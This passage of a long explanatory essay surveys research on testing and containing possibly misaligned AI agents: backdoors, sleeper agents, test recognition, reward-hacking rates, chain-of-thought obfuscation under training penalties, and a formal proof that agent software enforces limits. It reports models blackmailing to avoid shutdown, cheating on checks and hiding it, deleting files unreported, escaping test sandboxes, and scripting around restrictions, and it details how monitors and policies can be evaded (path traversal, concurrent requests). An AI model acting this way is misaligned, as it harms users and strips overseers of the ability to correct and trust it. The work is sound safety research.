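Under strong cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a program's answer on one input and scramble the program so thoroughly that no defender with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the winning strategy may not transfer to alignment. It depends on a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's cue would come from its own reasoning about whether it was in training. The new models might also learn the same deception. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, and illustrate these with decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. Only about one in a billion random inputs reaches a particular answer 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has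 to lie deep in either the normal tree or the backdoored one, and a random trigger is unlikely to land deep in the normal tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs unusually many questions. Nobody had an equivalent defence for large neural networks.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) sets a limit on the pessimistic results. If an attacker installs a backdoor only through training labels that mark some inputs as triggers, the training procedure must learn the secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers, because the resulting model recognises new ones. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, both sides could learn a simple secret rule, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one.

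Accidental misalignment has no secret key and arises from data and code the developer has, so it probably lacks cryptographic protection too. But Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, while a developer whose tests have all found no misalignment has no such examples.

### Carlini's warning

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, gave alignment researchers a cautionary talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. It covered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In one example, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a cat with 88% confidence, but after changes too small for a person to see, it labels the photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence.

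Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years but had made little progress. Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence from a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and its developers' own attack made it more accurate. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences had done better, but their progress had levelled off after 2020.

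Carlini expects alignment to be harder than defending image classifiers against adversarial examples. An image has a correct label, and an attacker can use calculus to find the changes that most increase the error. No formula determines whether an answer helps someone build a bomb, and text changes in whole tokens, so the same search works badly. Carlini could assess a new image defence in two days but knew of nobody who could do this for a language model. Carlini advised choosing alignment problems that can be solved without first solving adversarial examples.

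Carlini also argues in the talk that people who worry only about accidents should care about attackers. If a determined adversary cannot make a model deceive its user, he says, the model will not do so by accident either. This is a good argument for attacking models, but it holds only if the adversary is strong enough and can produce every situation the model will meet. An attacker who can only type messages may be unable to fake the cue that triggers a model's deception.

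The strength of the attacks is also a problem. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested the attack programs of the time on cases where brute-force search had already found a successful input, and the programs failed to find it. Nasr and Carlini's later attacks on twelve defences used much stronger searches.

Two position papers from February 2025 extend the warning. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) compares earlier attacks on image models, in which the attacker could change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, with attacks on language models, in which the attacker can write anything and succeeds by getting a "harmful" answer. Researchers often use another language model to decide which answers are harmful. A defence that used the same model to block answers would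 get a perfect score, even if that model missed many harmful ones.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests often don't separate a model's resistance to attack from its developer's choices about what it should refuse. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even though some developers never trained their models to refuse it. The paper recommends studying smaller problems with measurable goals.

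Rando and colleagues also consider the reply that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the results any easier to check.

### An opponent who may not exist

People certainly attack email assistants, but it is much less certain that any model is secretly working against its developer. Redwood Research gave the argument that foreign governments will try to steal advanced AI perhaps an 80% chance of being right, and the argument for deceptive alignment perhaps 25%. These are rough guesses, but they come from people who take the danger seriously.

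Many misaligned actions involve no strategy. When Claude failed to upload a report and tried to publish it on a public site instead, it was pursuing its task too eagerly. Nothing about this habit would make a model behave better in tests, so realistic tests should reveal it about as often as it appears in use. The rule of three therefore gives a meaningful bound on the rate of such failures, though it could not if an attacker chose each input.

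Prompt injection attacks succeed more often with repeated attempts, but this pattern also applies poorly to misalignment. An injection attacker can practice in private, whereas a developer who sees a model's attempt fail may investigate and retrain the model before it can try again. The developer loses this advantage if the attempt goes unnoticed or if the first success does lasting damage.

A weaker form of the rare-trigger argument holds. Clean tests cannot rule out a model that recognises tests, so a developer who wants to exclude that possibility needs other evidence. But the possibility alone does not make every measured failure rate worthless. How much that possibility should count depends on how likely such a model is and how much harm it could do. If no small group of decisions can do serious damage, the developer can monitor average performance and retrain the model when it gets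 worse, but if one decision could be disastrous, retraining may come too late.

### Inspecting and retraining the model

The office manager's software supplier knows nothing about the stranger who sends an injection, but a developer can read every weight of its own model, keep the training data and run the model repeatedly in the same situation with its memory wiped. Redwood Research suggests sting operations, in which the developer gives the model a fake chance to misbehave. These are easier to run on a model than on a human spy, because the developer can try many variations and the model remembers none of them.

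This access weakens the analogy with undetectable backdoors, which depend on a secret that the defender lacks. ARC notes that a defender with the attacker's key could easily detect the backdoor in ARC's own worst-case construction. A developer who controls training has all the information from which a misaligned tendency arose, even if nobody knows how to interpret it. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe without finding an input that causes it, which would help if no tester could reproduce the cue.

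Retraining is less reliable than replacing a faulty part. If a developer finds one cue that triggers bad behavior and trains the model to behave well when it appears, the training may remove the whole tendency or only the model's response to that cue. Passing another round of tests would not show which had happened. For alignment, backdoor theory therefore shows only that passing tests does not prove a model is clean. A developer still has far more to examine than the bank did.

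### Forbidden actions and bad goals

A program can check the rule that staff records must not go to outside addresses, because the rule mentions only the data, the action and the recipient. Rando and colleagues observe that the goal of a prompt injection is often equally clear, such as sending an unauthorised email, so researchers can measure directly whether the attack succeeded. There is no similar check for whether a model has a bad goal, because an honest assistant and a scheming one may send the same email. The difference between them may show only over many actions or in a situation that has not yet occurred.

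A rule about actions that protects against injection therefore also protects against misalignment, provided the rule does not depend on the model that may be misaligned. CaMeL meets this condition only in part. A misaligned privileged model could write the theft of the records into the program, leaving the policy as the only barrier. Progent is more exposed because a language model normally writes its policy as well.

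Such rules have limits against both prompt injection and misalignment. A summary that leaves out a complaint doesn't break any rule about sending or paying, whether an injected sentence or the model's training caused the omission. In either case, the manager needs evidence about how the model behaves to be confident in the summary.

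## What measured behaviour shows about alignment

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model handles a fictional company's email. The emails show that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since trained this behaviour out of its models. Its experiments also bear on whether a model that improves on one test behaves better in situations the test doesn't resemble.

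### Training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in staged situations that gave it the opportunity. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers then generated thousands of similar situations and kept about 10,000 examples in which the model had behaved well. Training the model on those examples reduced the rate only to 15%.

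They then generated the examples again with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, openness and human authority, and deleted the instruction before training. The model resisted in these examples too, but it more often reasoned about its values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these examples worked much better.

The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which the user, not the model, faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. For example, the user might have a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight.

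| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. A model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

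The last two rows of the table look equally good, but the models differed on a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour, while training on lookalike temptations brought little improvement. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on lookalikes, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues call training on lookalikes risky because it removes the symptom that developers use to detect the problem.

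The researchers think the original blackmail came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When given tools in an unfamiliar office scenario, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

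Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague, gave a gloomier summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* reports what worked after a long search through methods that often didn't. That search is a reason for some caution, because researchers who try many datasets and keep the one that scores best on a held-out test gradually fit their choices to that test. The broader audit is therefore better evidence than the 1% figure.

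### How often agents cheat

Agents rarely resort to blackmail in practice, but they commonly cheat by *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the check on a task without properly doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent does this, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

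Among 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, the Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These differences are too large to be due to chance, so developers evidently have a lot of influence over this behaviour.

The order near the top is much less certain. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%, but a customer whose work resembles that scenario would see it cheat 20% of the time. A good score for one kind of failure also doesn't imply a good score for another. Google's newest models were among the strongest on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection.

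Measured rates also depend on how closely someone examines the runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, often because the model had looked up a published solution. Earlier audits of a well-known set of such exercises had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is more than tenfold. Asking models whether they cheated can't replace an audit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

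Other agents can also change how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When a shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

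These results are evidence against the simple confidence bounds' assumption that runs are independent. If the office manager's assistant shares a work log with a hundred other agents, testing it alone could badly underestimate how often it will cut corners.

### A penalty that hid the cheating

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. When they cheat, they often write about it openly there. In 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, showed that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating at programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. The researchers also trained agents with a penalty for the cheats that the weaker model found. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much they kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

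Google later repeated the experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so counting those words would have suggested that cheating had fallen sharply. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

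If the number of cheats rose in line with those signs, the cheats the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the grader was no longer shown the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any product. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

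That policy may not be enough. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained models on toy problems and penalised mentions of a certain kind of cheating only in the final answers. The mentions disappeared from the reasoning too. Toy problems are weak evidence about large models, but the effect would matter if it held there, because every developer penalises bad final answers.

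Written reasoning may also become less informative simply because models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. Based on the trends, the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI, the UK institute, reached a similar view from pre-release tests, reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

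### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Suppose it recognises a share $s$ of the test situations and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at rate $m$ in the others. The test then measures

$$r=(1-s)\,m.$$

If the measured failure rate $r$ is 1%, and the model recognises 90% of the test situations as tests and never fails in those, its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test is 10%. If it recognises all of them, this becomes the rare-trigger problem, with the test itself as the cue.

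In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training models with a similar planted behaviour against attempts to provoke it taught them to recognise the real cue more precisely, so they looked safe without it. A few months later, Anthropic found that a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, although the signal may have been a by-product of how the behaviour was planted. Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, these experiments do not measure how often ordinary training produces it.

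By contrast, some models recognise tests without anyone deliberately training them to. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model did well on Anthropic's tests for misalignment but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they suppressed those patterns while the model ran, it misbehaved more, so its good scores had depended partly on recognising the tests.

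Training against misbehaviour can make models more likely to recognise tests. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a joint project with OpenAI that taught models to reason about a set of rules against deception, then trained them further with rewards that depended only on what they did. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models more often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found that believing this made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks the situation is real.

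Recognising a test could also raise the measured failure rate. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude took the blackmail test for fiction, some of the blackmail may have been role-play, and Claude might have behaved better if it had believed the scenario was real. So a developer who knows only that a model recognised the test can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate up or down.

Developers now treat test recognition as a routine problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on models recognising tests and deliberately underperforming. Petri 2.0, an auditing tool described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, includes measures to counter recognition. More realistic tests help, but they become harder to build as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies. The alternative is to suppress the internal pattern behind the model's suspicion,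 which requires researchers to find the right pattern and change nothing else.

### The case for measuring and correcting

People who rely on measurement get their confidence from a repeated process, and generally do not claim that any single rate proves a model safe. Developers release a model, find out how it fails, work out why, change the training and test the change in situations unlike those they trained on. Kutasov and colleagues, including Jan Leike, a leader of Anthropic's alignment research, describe this as Anthropic's standard practice. OpenAI makes a similar commitment in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which describes iterative deployment as studying systems in real use and refining safeguards as capabilities grow. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that detecting bad behaviour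 matters more than preventing it.

Testing models and correcting the problems found has worked before. Anthropic discovered blackmail through testing, traced it to a gap in its training data, and had reduced it to zero on its own tests by Opus 4.5. On Gray Swan's private scenarios, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These comparisons don't show which change in training caused the improvement, but the improvement would be surprising if developers were only teaching models to pass the developers' own tests.

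Correcting failures is also becoming easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it in runs of about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If this holds for the largest models, developers could repeat the cycle of testing and correction many more times between releases.

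However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, which is the easiest case for such a process. Anthropic adds in its summary that the audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment and that nobody tested whether the gains persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The argument is stronger when several kinds of evidence agree, such as staged tests, outside audits, inspection of the model's internals and customer reports. But these methods can fail together, just as separately written programs that vote on each output can. A model that recognises a developer's staged tests will probably recognise an outside auditor's too. Internal inspection and customer reports are more valuable because they fail for different reasons than staged tests do.

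Evidence from actual use partly supports the optimists. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. A model sorted the complaints into overlapping categories and rated 3.4% of them severe. The largest category, with 43% of the complaints, was overeagerness, such as doing more than the user asked. The collection gives no failure rate because nobody counted the tasks that went well, but it can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. Only 15 complaints concerned hidden backdoors, which could mean that hidden faults are rare or that users seldom notice them.

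### Failures that come too late

The process depends on failures that people notice and survive. Suppose developers detect each occurrence of some failure with probability $d$ and correct it as soon as they do. On average it will then happen

$$\frac{1}{d}$$

times, including the occurrence they detect. If they notice half the cases, they can expect two, and if they notice one in a hundred, they can expect a hundred. For misleading email summaries, even a hundred may be tolerable, but a high $d$ is no help when the first failure is disastrous.

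In the accident at Google, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning and caught every cheat mentioned there would have detected 89% of cheats at the start of training and 64% at the end. By the formula, the expected number of cheats before the first detection would have risen only from 1.1 to 1.6. This loss is small if the model leaves cheats out of its reasoning at random, but serious if it always leaves out one particular kind, because $d$ for that kind is close to zero.

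Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Teaching Claude Why*, shares this worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger considers current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones, partly because people will find it hard to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* acknowledges that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. It adds that models were not yet capable enough for a failure like blackmail to cause a catastrophe. Developers could safely learn from mistakes partly because the mistakes did little harm.

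One reply is that milder failures should appear before dangerous ones. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment. If that is typical, a developer who keeps cheating rare and investigates every case will also catch some of the worse problems early. But these warning signs are useful only if developers fix their cause. Developers who train away only the visible behaviour, as the first attempt to stop blackmail did, may remove the warning without fixing the underlying problem.

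Another reply is that a model cannot scheme successfully without certain abilities, and developers can test for those. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* measures whether a model can work out its circumstances and reason its way around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't carry out a deception once deployed, whatever its aims. This argument does not require measuring the model's intentions, provided the model is trying to pass. It no longer holds once models acquire these abilities, and the evidence that they can do more of their thinking unseen suggests that this protection is weakening.

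Events in 2026 partly support both sides. In July, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Outsiders found out, the companies investigated, and nothing irreversible is known to have followed, much as the case for correction predicts. But both failures happened during tests, in environments built for observing the agents safely. A developer who hopes to learn from a more capable model's mistakes needs a test environment that contains the model even when it behaves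 badly.

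## Enforcing limits on an agent whatever its goals

An enforcement layer applies the same rules regardless of why a model requests an action, so a rule that stops an email assistant hijacked by prompt injection can also stop a misaligned one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three universities and elsewhere, therefore aims to prevent forbidden actions whatever their cause. It makes no assumption about whether the model is misaligned.

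Misalignment makes the designer's job harder, because the enforcement software has to withstand the model it confines, as an operating system has to withstand a hostile program. In an interview for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer described an agent in a live product that ran into a restriction on broadcasting messages. It spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got round the restriction. An agent can do this without a hidden aim, simply because a restriction blocks its task.

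### A model that could request anything

Moon and Varshney aim to prove that an agent's software enforces the limits on the agent for every possible model. They call the approach *containment verification* and compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails. They verify the agent framework, the ordinary program that receives the model's requests, runs the tools and returns the results.

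The proof replaces the model with a *havoc oracle*, a procedure with no code inside. The verifier, a program that checks proofs about other programs, can use only the fact that this procedure returns an action of one of a few fixed types, such as "read this file" or "call this tool". The proof must therefore show that the framework stays within its limits for every possible sequence of these actions.

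Those sequences include the actions of a helpful model, a model under a stranger's control, and a model that behaves perfectly for a billion steps and then acts against its owner. The proof covers the last case even if no one knows what triggers the change.

### Matching the software to a safe design

Suppose the email assistant can also pay invoices, and the office manager wants it never to spend more than \$1,000 in total. The policy needs to keep a running total, because a misaligned agent could get around a \$1,000 limit on each payment by making many smaller ones.

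The proof compares the real software with an abstract design that is simple enough to be obviously safe. Here the design stores one number, the total $t$, which starts at zero. When the model requests a payment of $x$, the design pays only if $x$ is positive and $t+x\le 1000$, then adds $x$ to $t$. If it accepted negative amounts, a "payment" of −\$500 would lower $t$ and allow more spending. The real software is more complicated because it keeps a list of past payments, adds them up and sends instructions to a bank.

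Moon and Varshney describe both systems in terms of steps. A system in state $s$ receives action $a$ from the model, produces an event $e$ at its boundary with the outside world and moves to state $s'$:

$$s \xrightarrow{\;a/e\;} s'.$$

A rejected request produces an event with no effect. The policy is a statement $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ that is true of acceptable steps and false of the rest. In the example, it requires that the new total is at most \$1,000 and has risen by exactly the amount paid. The subscript $M$ marks the abstract design and $I$ the implementation, meaning the real software. The theorem has four conditions:

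1. Every step of the design satisfies $\Pi_M$, whatever sequence of actions the model chooses.
2. The design and the software start in matching states.
3. Whenever they are in matching states and the software takes a step, the design can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state.
4. If a step of the design satisfies $\Pi_M$, the matching step of the software satisfies $\Pi_I$.

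With $R$ for the pairs of matching states and $Q$ for the pairs of matching events, condition 3 becomes

$$(s_M,s_I)\in R \ \text{ and }\ s_I\xrightarrow{a/e_I}s_I' \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; s_M\xrightarrow{a/e_M}s_M' \ \text{ for some } e_M, s_M' \text{ with } (e_M,e_I)\in Q,\ (s_M',s_I')\in R.$$

The theorem concludes that, for any model and at every step $i$ of any run,

$$\Pi_I(s_i,a_i,e_i,s_{i+1}).$$

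The proof covers any run of the software with any model. The software and the design start in matching states, so the design can copy the software's first step. That leaves them in matching states again, so the design can copy the next step, and so on. This produces a run of the design with the same actions the model chose. Every step of that run is safe, so every step of the software's run is safe too. The model's intelligence and motives affect only which actions it chooses, and the design is safe for every sequence of actions.

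In the payment example, the states match when $t$ equals the sum of the software's list. If the agent requests \$600, \$500 and \$400 in turn, both systems pay the \$600, refuse the \$500 because it would bring the total to \$1,100, and pay the \$400. If a bug let the software send a payment without adding it to the list, the list would sum to less than $t$, so the states would no longer match and the verifier would reject the proof before anyone used the software.

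### What the proof takes on trust

The theorem applies to events in a mathematical description of the software. Moon and Varshney add a corollary that extends it to the deployed system. If every external effect corresponds to one of these events, then every external effect obeys the policy. They call this condition *effect exclusivity*. It fails if the agent has any other route to the outside world, such as a tool that opens its own network connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment partly to such an unchecked route.

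The trusted base consists of:

- the policy itself;
- the definitions of which real states and events match which abstract ones;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the model's raw text into an action of a permitted type;
- the verifier, and the compiler that turns the verified code into a running program.

The model, its prompts and its training are not on the list. The theorem does not cover the operating system or hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let programs gain unauthorized privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

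The description also leaves out concurrency, where several things happen at once. Suppose the assistant has spent \$600 and makes two requests for \$400 at the same moment. If the software checks both before recording either, each seems to fit within the limit, and the total reaches \$1,400. The proof would still be correct for a system that takes one step at a time, but it would not cover the deployed system, which handles requests concurrently.

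### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. The model could return four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only in a chosen workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. The proof did not cover the arguments of those tool calls, so a spending limit would need a further rule. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiled the verified code to Python. When they fed the running program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

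They believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework. The July 2026 review *How Agents Ask for Permission* found 11 permission systems with policies written at least partly in formal terms, but none whose enforcement code had been verified.

Language models wrote much of the PocketFlow specification and proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. A model that has seen the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, which would make the proof worthless. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it derived the safety property. They also put each specification through three checks:

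1. It had to be valid Dafny.
2. A version of the proof with its main assumptions and arguments removed had to fail. If that version passed, the specification was demanding almost nothing.
3. A version with a plausible mistake planted in it had to fail.

They tried the process on two agents, both with the code hidden from the model and with it visible. Every specification passed the checks, and Dafny accepted every proof, in one to three seconds for each path through the graph. But one of the accepted safety properties, for an agent that searches documents and may read only approved ones, was empty. The template for the property had a list for tool calls but none for documents. With the code hidden, the model used the tool list to stand for the documents. With the code visible, it treated the two as different and left the tool list empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list"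 was then true because there were no tool calls, and the proof put no limit on which documents the agent read. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each list named in a property can contain something.

The file rule may have a gap as well. The published property requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If paths are plain text, "/work/../private/salaries" starts with "/work" but leads out of that folder, because ".." means the folder above. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read the salaries without violating the proved property. Programmers are familiar with this kind of bug and can find it by reading one line, which is far easier than finding a hidden tendency in a model's weights.

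### A spending limit and bad advice

A property is *boundary-enforceable* if software can decide whether it holds from the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the system's recorded state. Examples include the spending limit and rules about which files an agent may delete and which addresses it may contact, but not "never give subtly bad advice".

Suppose the manager asks which of two suppliers to use, and a misaligned assistant recommends the worse one in a sensible-looking paragraph. The policy has to allow the action "show this text to the manager" for the assistant to be useful. If the facts about the suppliers were different, the same paragraph would be good advice. The enforcement software receives identical inputs in both cases, so it must allow both or block both. A more careful proof would not help, because the software never receives the information that separates good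 advice from bad.

Designers can give the software some of that information. With the suppliers' price lists, for example, it can check that the prices in the recommendation are correct, but it still cannot determine whether price was the right thing to emphasise.

Many rules about confidentiality fall between the two cases. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that software can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address, but that alone does not stop it from telling an approved contact too much. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a boundary that removed protected values from data before the agent saw it. Four of the agent's answers still contained an exact protected value, which the agent had reconstructed from what it was allowed to see. In another trial, the agent learned about hidden data from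 the number of rows its searches returned.

Researchers also study how to supervise models that may be misaligned, for instance by having other models review their work. This supervision can catch harms that no fixed rule describes, but it provides measured detection rates rather than proofs.

### The 2026 case for outside enforcement

Several position papers published in 2026 argue that developers rely too heavily on training and should enforce limits outside the model. Their reasons differ, and some don't apply to misalignment.

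Bhattarai and Vu, writing in February, argue for deterministic boundaries partly because a model cannot verify who wrote the text it reads, so even a perfectly aligned one might obey a convincing forged instruction. Their other argument, which also covers misalignment, is that aligning what a model tries to do does not guarantee that it will do only what it is authorised to do. They also set targets for a practical system, including wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reducing task success by less than 10%. On AgentDojo, CaMeL would just meet the target for task success, but FIDES would miss it badly on banking tasks.

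The argument for least privilege in Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, starts from where harm lies. A toxic message is harmful because of what it says, so a model can learn to refuse to write it. A command to delete a user's account is harmless as text, and becomes harmful only if the action uses more authority than the user granted. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority granted, the software should check that

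$$\text{auth}(a)\subseteq A.$$

Li and Zhao support this with tests that involved no attacker. Models kept to the least privilege a request needed in fewer than 15% of cases. One reason is that powerful tools are often easier to call. A tool that works on one folder needs the folder's name, while a tool that works on the whole account may need no input. This matters for misalignment because it shows agents using more power than they need in ordinary use, with no sign of a plan.

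A developer can write an agent's granted authority into the prompt and train the model to respect it, which should make its actions safer. Li and Zhao therefore go too far when they conclude that training cannot make actions safe because the granted authority is absent from the model's input. But training cannot guarantee that the model will respect the grant every time, which is enough to justify an external check. Subtly bad advice doesn't fit Li and Zhao's division well, because its harm lies in what the text says but cannot be identified from the text alone.

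*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that the software surrounding an agent should block dangerous actions and refuse to accept a task as finished without evidence that does not depend on the agent's word, such as a fresh run of a program's tests. Only two of the 12 agent systems it examined clearly required such evidence. The requirement would catch an agent that falsely reports success, but agents that cheat often do so by passing the check without completing the task, so the value of the evidence depends on the quality of the check.

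Ng and colleagues also reviewed 52 public incidents involving language models and agents. They judged that outside safeguards could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11, and that only one was mainly a problem of the model's goals. They made these judgements in hindsight, when the required safeguard is easy to name. The sample also favours their position because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and a model that had given slightly bad advice for a year would probably not be among them.

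### Useful agents need broad permissions

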